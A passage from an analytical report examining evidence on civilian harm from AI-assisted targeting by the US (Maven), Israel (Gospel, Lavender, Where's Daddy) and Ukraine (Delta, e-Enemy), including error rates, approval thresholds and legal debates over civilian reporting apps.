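The US military rejected his account. It concluded in 2020 that the men were enemy fighters, because they had driven towards US troops and ignored warning shots. The American broadcaster NPR sued for a copy of the review and described its contents in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. and watched it drive 165 metres along an unlit road. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it, and the strike followed. NPR calculated that a driver going only 15 miles an hour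 would have had two or three seconds to react. When the men got out and ran, US forces fired at them again.

A pilot believed that explosions after the first hit meant there were weapons on board, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded. They did not contact Barakat. A military analyst recommended writing a short top-secret note on the intelligence used to classify the men as combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. In 2024 Central Command told NPR that a second review was nearly finished (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*). Shabibi reports that the US never released the results.

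It is not entirely certain that the vehicle Maven detected was Barakat's van. Shabibi treats them as the same, but NPR (2020) reported that General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the raid, called the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent", so there may have been others.

If Maven detected the van, it was correct that there was a vehicle on the road. No published account suggests that the software classified the van as hostile. Soldiers made that judgement in the dark, in about a minute. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, calls the case a misidentification by people. But the detection may have drawn their attention to the van. Better detection gives troops more objects to judge without giving them more time or telling them who is inside a vehicle.

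### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. The Pentagon later admitted killing a civilian in the strikes, and the family received a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The letter contained no explanation of what had happened, and his brother says no US compensation followed.

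Later that February, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, put her statement together with the letter and suggested that this was the first time any military had admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

The evidence for the death is strong. Most sources said that al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, although Airwars records that one source listed him among a militia brigade's dead. It is much less certain that AI played a part, because Moore was talking about the night's targets in general. Central Command first told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one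 of the 85 Moore had described. The second answer makes the first weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to select the target, so an investigation could easily find no sign of AI because nobody had looked for one.

If Maven did find the car, the failure may have come at a later step, when someone had to check for people nearby and estimate the harm to them. Al-Rawi was next to the car, and nothing suggests that the software picked him out. Only the record of the strike could show whether the failure came at that later step.

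### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looked for a pattern across many strikes. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (2026) explains that the list of strikes that used Maven is secret, so Shabibi compared all alleged US strikes in the two years before it arrived with those in the two years after. The first three rows below use numbers that Bot Mutiny took from his article, and the last row follows from them.

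| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times the share |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the rise in deaths per strike.

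The change in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence by itself. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The number of deaths per strike is no more stable, since a single strike can add ten deaths.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The general who then led US special operations in Africa told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could previously target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab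 only if they threatened the United States, but could now kill anyone they judged to be a member. Around the same time, the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without Maven.

The dates make it harder to separate the two causes. The looser rules covered only about nine of the 24 months before Maven and, as far as is known, all 24 months after it. Strikes were also already increasing. US Africa Command counted 35 in 2017, most of them presumably before Maven arrived in December, and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The troops in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so for part of the "after" period Maven was in the country but wasn't helping anyone find targets.

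Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign. That figure includes only claims that the US confirmed or that Airwars rated "fair", its grade for reports from at least two credible sources. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years. Unless Airwars has revised its records since, some of the deaths he counts must come from weaker reports. Africa Command argues that al-Shabaab coerces people into making false claims.

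The command has undercounted civilian deaths at least once. After a strike in April 2018, it announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. The military's investigation, which The Intercept (2023) obtained, shows that Americans watching the strike mistook the woman and the four-year-old for a single survivor running away, and fired again. Maven's supporters hope image detection will prevent this kind of human mistake, but this one happened four months after Maven reached Somalia.

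A before-and-after comparison can show that more Somali civilians died in the second period and that any improvement from Maven was too small to detect among the other changes, but not what would have happened under the looser rules without the software. Maven might have made strikes worse, or it might have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" with so little disclosure, though his headline will give many readers a firmer impression. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the statement Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

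A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. It would also have to account for commanders using the software on harder targets. The test requires a record of whether Maven contributed to each strike. Keeping one seems feasible, since the agency responsible for Maven's image detection already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and staff could copy that notice into the target's folder.

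## Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy in Gaza

The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are programs that the Israeli army used to find targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy signals when a listed person is at home. As with Maven, outsiders can rarely tell which strikes the software contributed to, but they know much more about how officers used it, because some of those officers talked to reporters. Wood and colleagues point out that such interviews are the main source on Lavender. Nearly all the officers withheld their names, and the army disputes their most serious claims.

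### The Gospel

The Israeli air force ran out of targets after three weeks of bombing in the 2014 war and after ten days in the 2021 war, according to *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by the news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The army had set up a division in 2019 to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff until early 2023, said in an interview that the army had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the division's "machine" produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. He was comparing quiet years with a war, when an enemy moves and fires more, so the software probably explains only part of the increase.

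The most detailed description of the Gospel is in Dwoskin's (2024) *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. The army keeps intercepted messages, satellite images, drone footage and social media posts in one store, which soldiers call "the pool". The Gospel runs hundreds of prediction programs on this data and gives the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said it did a week's work in 30 minutes.

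An analyst then vetted each recommendation, and a senior officer added those that passed to the "target bank", the army's store of targets ready for attack. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. It is unclear how much of this process remained in place after the first weeks of the war. A member of the targets division told +972 that staff worked through a checklist without time to study a target in depth, and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

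According to Dwoskin, the army announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets in Gaza. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000, and it said the software was also reducing civilian casualties, but critics called this unproven in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

Some of these strikes would have been indefensible even with perfect detection, because correctly finding a Hamas link in part of a building does not by itself justify destroying the whole building. In the first five days, by the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that covers tower blocks, universities, banks and government offices. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier wars told +972 that they looked for towers where half a floor had some link to Hamas, and that the real purpose was to shock civilians into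 putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff replied that every strike had a legitimate military target.

### Lavender

The best public evidence on how Lavender works comes from a lecture an Israeli officer gave in February 2023, before the war. He headed data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, which also kept an archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

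The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. Analysts give the software data on people the army already believes to be militants, who are the "positive" examples. Everyone else is unlabelled. The software works out which characteristics the known militants share and rates other people by how closely they resemble them. The lecturer said that officers then "rank the results and determine the threshold", and that humans made the final decisions.

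As with SKYNET, the weak point is the lack of confirmed civilians in the training data. A police officer or a militant's brother may have the same contacts as a militant, and software trained without labelled examples of such people will be poor at telling them apart. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, identified a similar gap in the Gospel, because the army had discarded its records of potential targets that analysts had examined and rejected.

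Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 and Local Call investigation that revealed the program's name. Nobody outside the army has a list of the characteristics it uses. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gave examples for a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book published under a pen name. They included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, as well as changing phones every few months and moving house often, both of which are common among people fleeing bombardment.

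Lavender's training examples were also questionable. An officer who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on civil defence workers' phone records as examples of militants will wrongly flag other civil defence workers.

### Where's Daddy

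Where's Daddy uses phone location to alert officers when a listed person enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli army uses such a tool but could not confirm any other technical detail, so the other details depend on Abraham's sources.

They described several such programs, which followed thousands of people at once. When one of these people came home, an officer received an alert and marked the house for bombing. The officers preferred to strike homes because they could easily link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house, whereas finding a man at a military position took more work. In the first two weeks they added several thousand names to the programs, including the members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One officer said they later added everyone Lavender had marked. Another told Abraham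 that he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, which in retrospect seemed to him "a serious decision".

Entering a man's name into Where's Daddy made surveillance of his movements the first stage of an attack on him. The remaining questions were when he would be home and how many people he lived with.

The Israeli military could not reliably tell whether a target was home or who else was in the building. A phone signal shows roughly where a phone is, and Human Rights Watch considers it too inaccurate to place a particular person in a building. One officer described an alert at 8 p.m. for a house that the air force bombed at 3 a.m. By then the targeted man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

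Some units had better evidence than phone data. Dwoskin reports that soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method her source would not describe, and used face recognition to compare them with pictures in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but the soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether the people were still active in Hamas.

### Estimating how many civilians were in the house

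Officers also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time working out who was in a house. Abraham's sources said that software now took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbours had gone, a house of ten people counted as five. To save time, nobody watched the house to see whether the estimate was right. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

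A soldier gave Dwoskin a similar account of a plan to bomb about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software used the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided this by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a building showed green and analysts could pass it to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that children don't have phones and that batteries run out.

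Human Rights Watch reports that Gaza had about 1.04 million active phone subscriptions before the war, or 0.45 per resident. If the software counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would appear about 45% full, and it would turn green with roughly 55% of its people still there. The program may have corrected for this, but the soldier's complaint about children suggests it did not. Israel had also cut off Gaza's electricity, which left many phones uncharged.

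Data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 support part of these accounts. The data were in the source code of an Israeli army website, apparently published by mistake. They divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each that matched a census from about ten years earlier. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but they resemble what reporters had seen in an Israeli command room in October 2023.

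### What six officers told +972

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets during the war. Not all six confirmed every claim, as the table shows.

| Claim | Who made it | The army's response |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | It denied that such a kill list existed |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | It gave no error rate |
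| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One senior officer, "B." | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits | It assesses the expected harm of each strike individually |
| The army sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander | Several officers | It does not strike when the expected harm is excessive |

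The officers traced all this to a policy decision. In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it decided to extend this to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Intelligence staff could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but they had never tracked the junior men and mostly did not know who they were.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and found that 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results without looking at the intelligence behind them. For junior targets, the only identity check left was to confirm that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers could do this by listening to the person's voice.

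That sample replaced the validation of individual names. From it the army could estimate how accurate the list was on average, but not whether any particular man belonged on it. One officer defended this by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target" and that a junior militant did not justify the work. B. added that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument deserves some weight, since angry people also choose targets badly. But the army could have used Lavender to restrain such a soldier and still required someone calmer to check each name.

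The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One, "E.", said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said that Lavender's list was approved about two weeks in and used most widely several weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the list had much less time to do harm than the other accounts imply. Abraham's sources agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer bombing junior militants at home in large numbers.

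The limits on civilian deaths also changed. B. said that officers hardly considered civilian deaths in the first week, when the limit was 15 for each junior militant. The limit then fell to five, which ruled out strikes on most family homes, and later rose again. One officer said that the army approved the killing of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. Other reporting gives similar limits. Dwoskin cites a figure of about 15 civilians per low-level militant from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, and a figure of 20 from The New York Times. A former legal adviser to the army told her that in 2014 the limit had been one civilian for a senior militant. Abraham quotes the US general Peter Gersten as saying that the usual American limit for a low-level commander in the war against Islamic State was zero.

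The limit of 15 was a maximum, so it does not show how many civilians a typical strike killed. The army cannot have killed anywhere near 15 civilians for each of the 37,000 people on the list, because that would come to 555,000 deaths, about twelve times the 45,000 that Gaza's health officials had counted in total by December 2024.

The dispute over these limits is partly about their purpose. Under US doctrine, a high estimate of civilian deaths sends the decision to a more senior person, who still has to weigh it. The Israeli officer "A." instead described a number below which nobody weighed anything. The army says that it does not make such assessments "categorically". Both sides could accept that a number existed, but proportionality under the law depends on whether anyone still made a judgement when the estimate fell below it.

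### What a 10% error means

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Unlike the SKYNET rates, the 10% is already the share of the list that was wrong, so it needs no adjustment for how rare militants are, though it is uncertain for other reasons.

The 10% error rate came from a sample of "several hundred". If that meant 300, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% through chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere writes that the 10% counted as errors were not members of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. If the staff counted these employees as correct matches, more than 10% of the people on the list were not fighters.

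The sample also could not detect mistakes that happened later. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed that person at home. In such cases the name may have been right on the day of the check. The officers said that nobody checked afterwards who had died in strikes on junior men, so the army could not discover these mistakes and correct its error rate.

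The share of wrong names also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times the definition of an operative became so broad that the software flagged police and civil defence staff. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores than those already on the list, so if the scores are at all informative, a larger share of the added people are innocent. The numbers below illustrate this effect and are invented, except for the 37,000 and the 10%, which come from the officers.

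| Threshold | People on the list | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong | Share wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 16% |
| 60 | 50,000 | 7,600 | 15% | 30% |

If an officer lowered the threshold from 70 to 60 because the day's targets had run out, the overall error rate would still be 15%, which he may find tolerable. But almost one in three of the people he added would be there by mistake, and those added people are the ones he would attack that day.

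The 10% error rate came from a sample that staff drew about two weeks into the war, so it is risky to apply it to all 37,000 people. B. said that the list reached 37,000 "at its peak" and that its length changed constantly. No one has disclosed how long the list was on the day of the sample, or what threshold the staff used. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had identified all of them, a list of 37,000 would have included 7,000 other people. Many of these may have been members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the smaller group that Lavender was also used to find. If not, the error rate was closer to 19%. An estimate of 3,700 misidentified people looks low for the list at its longest.

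### The army's denial

The army's statement to The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and to keep information on militants up to date. The army said that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently, and commanders to assess the military gain and the civilian harm for each. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

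Parts of the statement are compatible with what the officers said. In the terms of the targeting cycle, a list of people with high scores is a list of nominations, not of confirmed operatives. Much of the statement concerns what directives require, whereas the officers described what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

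The army's denial that it uses software to predict who is a terrorist is much harder to accept. The head of data science at Unit 8200 had described such software, including its ranking and threshold, in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University the year before. The army could reply that he was talking about a different tool, or one it had stopped using, but it gave neither explanation in its statement. Dwoskin's sources later described Lavender's scores independently of Abraham's sources. It is therefore fairly well settled that Lavender scored people, but the evidence for what officers did with a score before a strike still comes from testimony.

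### The dispute over the 20-second check

Dwoskin describes more variation in the checking than Abraham does. In the early days, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's "target factory", and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took them between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war, the army reduced this to one.

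That is still a check, though a weaker one than before, but Dwoskin also heard of cases with no check. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the army's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said, as B. had, that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. This person found it acceptable that "they cut the work in half" at the beginning of the war, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

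Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report an experiment on how military cadets use advice from algorithms in *What is Human in Judgment?* In a footnote, they write that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's report for this.

Her report does not support such a firm correction. A minimum of three minutes contradicts the idea that 20 seconds was normal throughout the army, but the same report also describes the male-only check, citing a source who seems to be independent of B. B. said that he would invest 20 seconds "at this stage", meaning the check of a man's identity, and that an examination of the likely civilian deaths followed, so he was not claiming that the whole decision took 20 seconds. The most likely explanation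 is that practice varied between units and weeks. B. probably described his own work accurately, but people who repeat his figure as the rule for all 37,000 names go beyond the evidence.

Lack of staff does not fully explain checks as short as his. If the 300 soldiers had each worked eight hours a day only on Lavender's list, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about eight days. They had plenty of other work, so it would have taken longer. But the army was choosing how much time a junior militant deserved, as the officer who defended the practice said openly.

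### Who decided

According to the army, an analyst decided whether each person was a lawful target and a commander decided whether to strike, with Lavender as one source of information. If so, the analyst and commander are responsible for any mistake.

In Abraham's account, hardly anyone decided whether to target an individual junior militant. Senior officers settled thousands of cases at once with a few decisions: they made every member of Hamas's military wing a target at home, accepted the 10% error rate found in the sample, and set the number of civilians who could die. More junior officers then lowered the threshold or added names to the tracking software. The article's subtitle overstates the software's role by describing the machine as "directing" the bombing. Lavender would have produced a much shorter list if officers had set the threshold higher, and no list of men to bomb at home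 if the army had kept its earlier policy.

Kahn and her colleagues present their reading as a correction, but it is close to Abraham's on this point. The confidence level that a commander accepts is the same thing as the threshold and the error rate, and B. described people changing both. The two accounts differ over how much an analyst could correct afterwards. Dwoskin's evidence suggests that this depended on where the analyst served. An analyst who had to find a human source could reject a name, but soldiers had no way to do so in a unit that had dropped all the checks.

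Former senior officials told Dwoskin that intelligence reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or from software. One said that "everything was treated as the same". An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but a general reading the report would not have known that it relied on one. An internal audit had also found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell when people meant the fruit.

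### Evidence since 2024

About nine months into the war, the British defence think tank RUSI pointed out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody outside the Israeli army can measure Lavender's errors without access to the system. RUSI nevertheless concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Later work has mostly interpreted the 2023 and 2024 accounts. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a June 2025 UN report in which the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories named all three programs as tools that generate target lists. The UN report gives the claim more standing, but the quoted passage contains no new measurement.

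In September 2026 the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. The interview's title, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), fits the officers' testimony, since people set acceptable levels of error and civilian deaths before they knew who the victims would be. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which the army could defend in law.

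Nobody knows how many deaths in Gaza resulted from the software. Abraham cites UN figures showing that more than half of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families, many of whom died together at home. These figures are good evidence that the army bombed many occupied homes. They don't show how the army chose those homes, because the Gospel also proposed family homes and analysts had their own lists. The officers said Lavender's list was approved halfway through that month, so many of these deaths must have happened before then.

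There is less evidence on Lebanon and Iran. Unit 8200's target bank included people and sites belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and Dwoskin reports that the army bought computing power for its algorithms because it expected a war there. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, citing internal army documents, described a system called Server in the Sky that runs on board Israeli Hermes drones. It finds and classifies objects in the drones' video and determines whether to send the information to headquarters, aircraft or ground troops. Haaretz reported that drones with these capabilities flew over Gaza and Lebanon and later over Iran. Server in the Sky is closer to Maven's original job of searching video than to scoring a population, and the reporting on it does not show that Israel used Lavender outside Gaza.

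## Delta and civilian phone reports in Ukraine

Delta is a digital map on which the Ukrainian armed forces record Russian positions and choose what to attack. The war is between two regular armies, so most targets are troops and equipment, and many observers credit Delta with helping Ukraine's smaller army hold its ground. The US Army secretary has called Delta "absolutely incredible", according to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from the eastern front. Germany is about to become the first NATO country to use it, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*. Ukraine also asks civilians to report Russian forces by phone. These reports can lead to strikes, and lawyers disagree about whether civilians who send them keep their legal protection from attack.

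### From a drone video to a gun crew

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka created Delta after war with Russian-backed separatists broke out in 2014. The group's drones could find targets, but the information reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. The Defence Ministry took over the system in 2023. Delta now combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and reports from soldiers. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* compares it with CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. Soldiers add more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta's map every month. Each object has a classification, an image and a way to contact whoever reported it.

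James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with an American assistance group for Ukraine, describes a typical sequence in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator has thirty live drone feeds on screen, and a program called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. The operator checks the picture, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as a "howitzer" or just a "car", and publishes it to the map. Users nearby see it at once. If the local commander already has the authority to attack, a crew can strike without asking a higher headquarters.

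In the terms of the targeting cycle, the operator nominates the vehicle by publishing it and does much of the validation by classifying it. The commander responsible for the area then approves the strike. Andreasen admires this arrangement because it is more direct than the US Army's usual process, in which a report goes up through an intelligence section and a headquarters before the order comes back down. The drawback is that fewer people have to look at a target before the attack. He warns that an outdated coordinate or a weak identification can send a perfectly working drone to the wrong place.

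In 2025 the Defence Ministry reported that Avengers could find about 70% of the enemy equipment in a video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* The 70% figure does not measure how often Avengers marks a tractor as a military vehicle, the error that endangers civilians.

Two other programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, help get targets to the artillery. According to a June 2022 magazine article, *Ukraine Conflict*, GIS Arta takes data from drones, phones and rangefinders and sends each request for fire to the nearest available weapon. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* adds that gun crews can set up, fire and move on within minutes, before the Russians fire back. Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units, shares data with Delta, although CSIS found that the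 two systems were not fully integrated. Kahn and colleagues class Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva as decision support.

### How much time the software saves

The clearest figure comes from the chief of staff of a battalion in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate, and he did not explain how the times were measured. The Ukrainian outlet NV repeated it under the headline *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, although he was talking about artillery.

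Other claims cover different parts of the process. Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that before Delta, passing on target data alone could take up to 72 hours, and that the whole process now takes minutes, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*. *Ukraine Conflict* repeated an unattributed report that GIS Arta had cut some response times from 20 minutes to under one minute.

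The last figure cannot include the flight time of a shell fired from long range. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* puts the flight time of a 155mm shell over 25 kilometres at 75 seconds, and the physical limit for a full cycle at about three minutes. The Khartiia officer's estimate is therefore plausible, and if it is right, better software could save his gunners very little more time. Some of the improvement must also come from the huge increase in drones, which let crews see targets they would once have had to wait for.

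### What happens to a civilian's report

Ukrainians can report Russian troops and vehicles through e-Enemy (eVorog in Ukrainian), a government chatbot. They log in through Diia, the state app they also use for taxes and passports. In March 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said the login shows that reports come from real Ukrainians rather than Russians spreading hoaxes, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. He also called the reports "depersonalized" and "high-quality".

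The login checks who sent a report, but not whether the report is accurate. An honest person can mistake a Ukrainian lorry for a Russian one, or report soldiers who leave the building an hour later. Fedorov did not describe how analysts catch such mistakes. According to The Economist, residents of Kherson reported a warehouse through e-Enemy, and a strike destroyed it the next day. That left enough time to inspect the building by drone, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

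The Ministry of Digital Transformation has called each report as valuable as drone or satellite images. By September 2024 it had counted more than 628,000 reports in two and a half years, according to UNN's *Ukrainians sent 628 thousand messages via eVorog chatbot*. Soldiers add roughly that many objects to Delta in a month. The total averages about 4,800 reports a week, but by March 2025 civilians were sending hundreds a week, according to Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly*, so most of the reports probably date from early in the war. Civilians' reports are likely to matter most in occupied towns, where Ukraine has few other observers on the ground.

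A second app, ePPO, is for air defence. The user chooses "rocket", "drone" or another category, points the phone at the object and presses a button. The phone sends its location and direction to nearby air defence units, which use them alongside radar. A false report on ePPO usually wastes a crew's attention, but one on e-Enemy could lead to an attack on a building full of civilians.

### Whether the sender loses protection from attack

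Both sides of the dispute over these apps use a three-part test from the ICRC to decide whether a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause the harm directly or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must be to help one side at the other's expense.

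Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, who teach at US military colleges, apply the test to ePPO in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022). They conclude that users sometimes lose protection from attack, but not merely by having the app on their phones. In the first reported success, a Ukrainian crew received data from the app and within seconds engaged a missile that radar had not picked up, so the causal link was direct. Russian forces may attack a person who is looking for missiles to report, and need not count him as a civilian when they weigh the harm from a strike nearby.

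DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, holds that civilians who send such reports take a direct part in hostilities only in exceptional cases. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of direct participation. These include supplying exact coordinates as part of a specific attack, and sending a report shortly before an attack that serves as the main information for it.

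The missile case seems to meet even this narrower test. An e-Enemy report is much further from meeting it if staff confirm the sighting with their own drone, because the army then attacks on the basis of the drone's footage. Checking the sighting would therefore strengthen the sender's claim to protection, as well as reduce the risk of hitting the wrong building.

The two sides disagree more sharply about people who report regularly. Under the ICRC's approach, a civilian regains protection after each report. Schmitt and Biggerstaff consider this unworkable and argue that a regular user remains a lawful target until he clearly stops. A villager who reports a convoy every Tuesday would be a lawful target for a few minutes a week under the ICRC's approach, but even while asleep under theirs. Schmitt argues in the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information,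 A Postscript* (2022) that people who use an app to warn other civilians of air raids stay protected, as do people who have no reason to know that an army receives their data.

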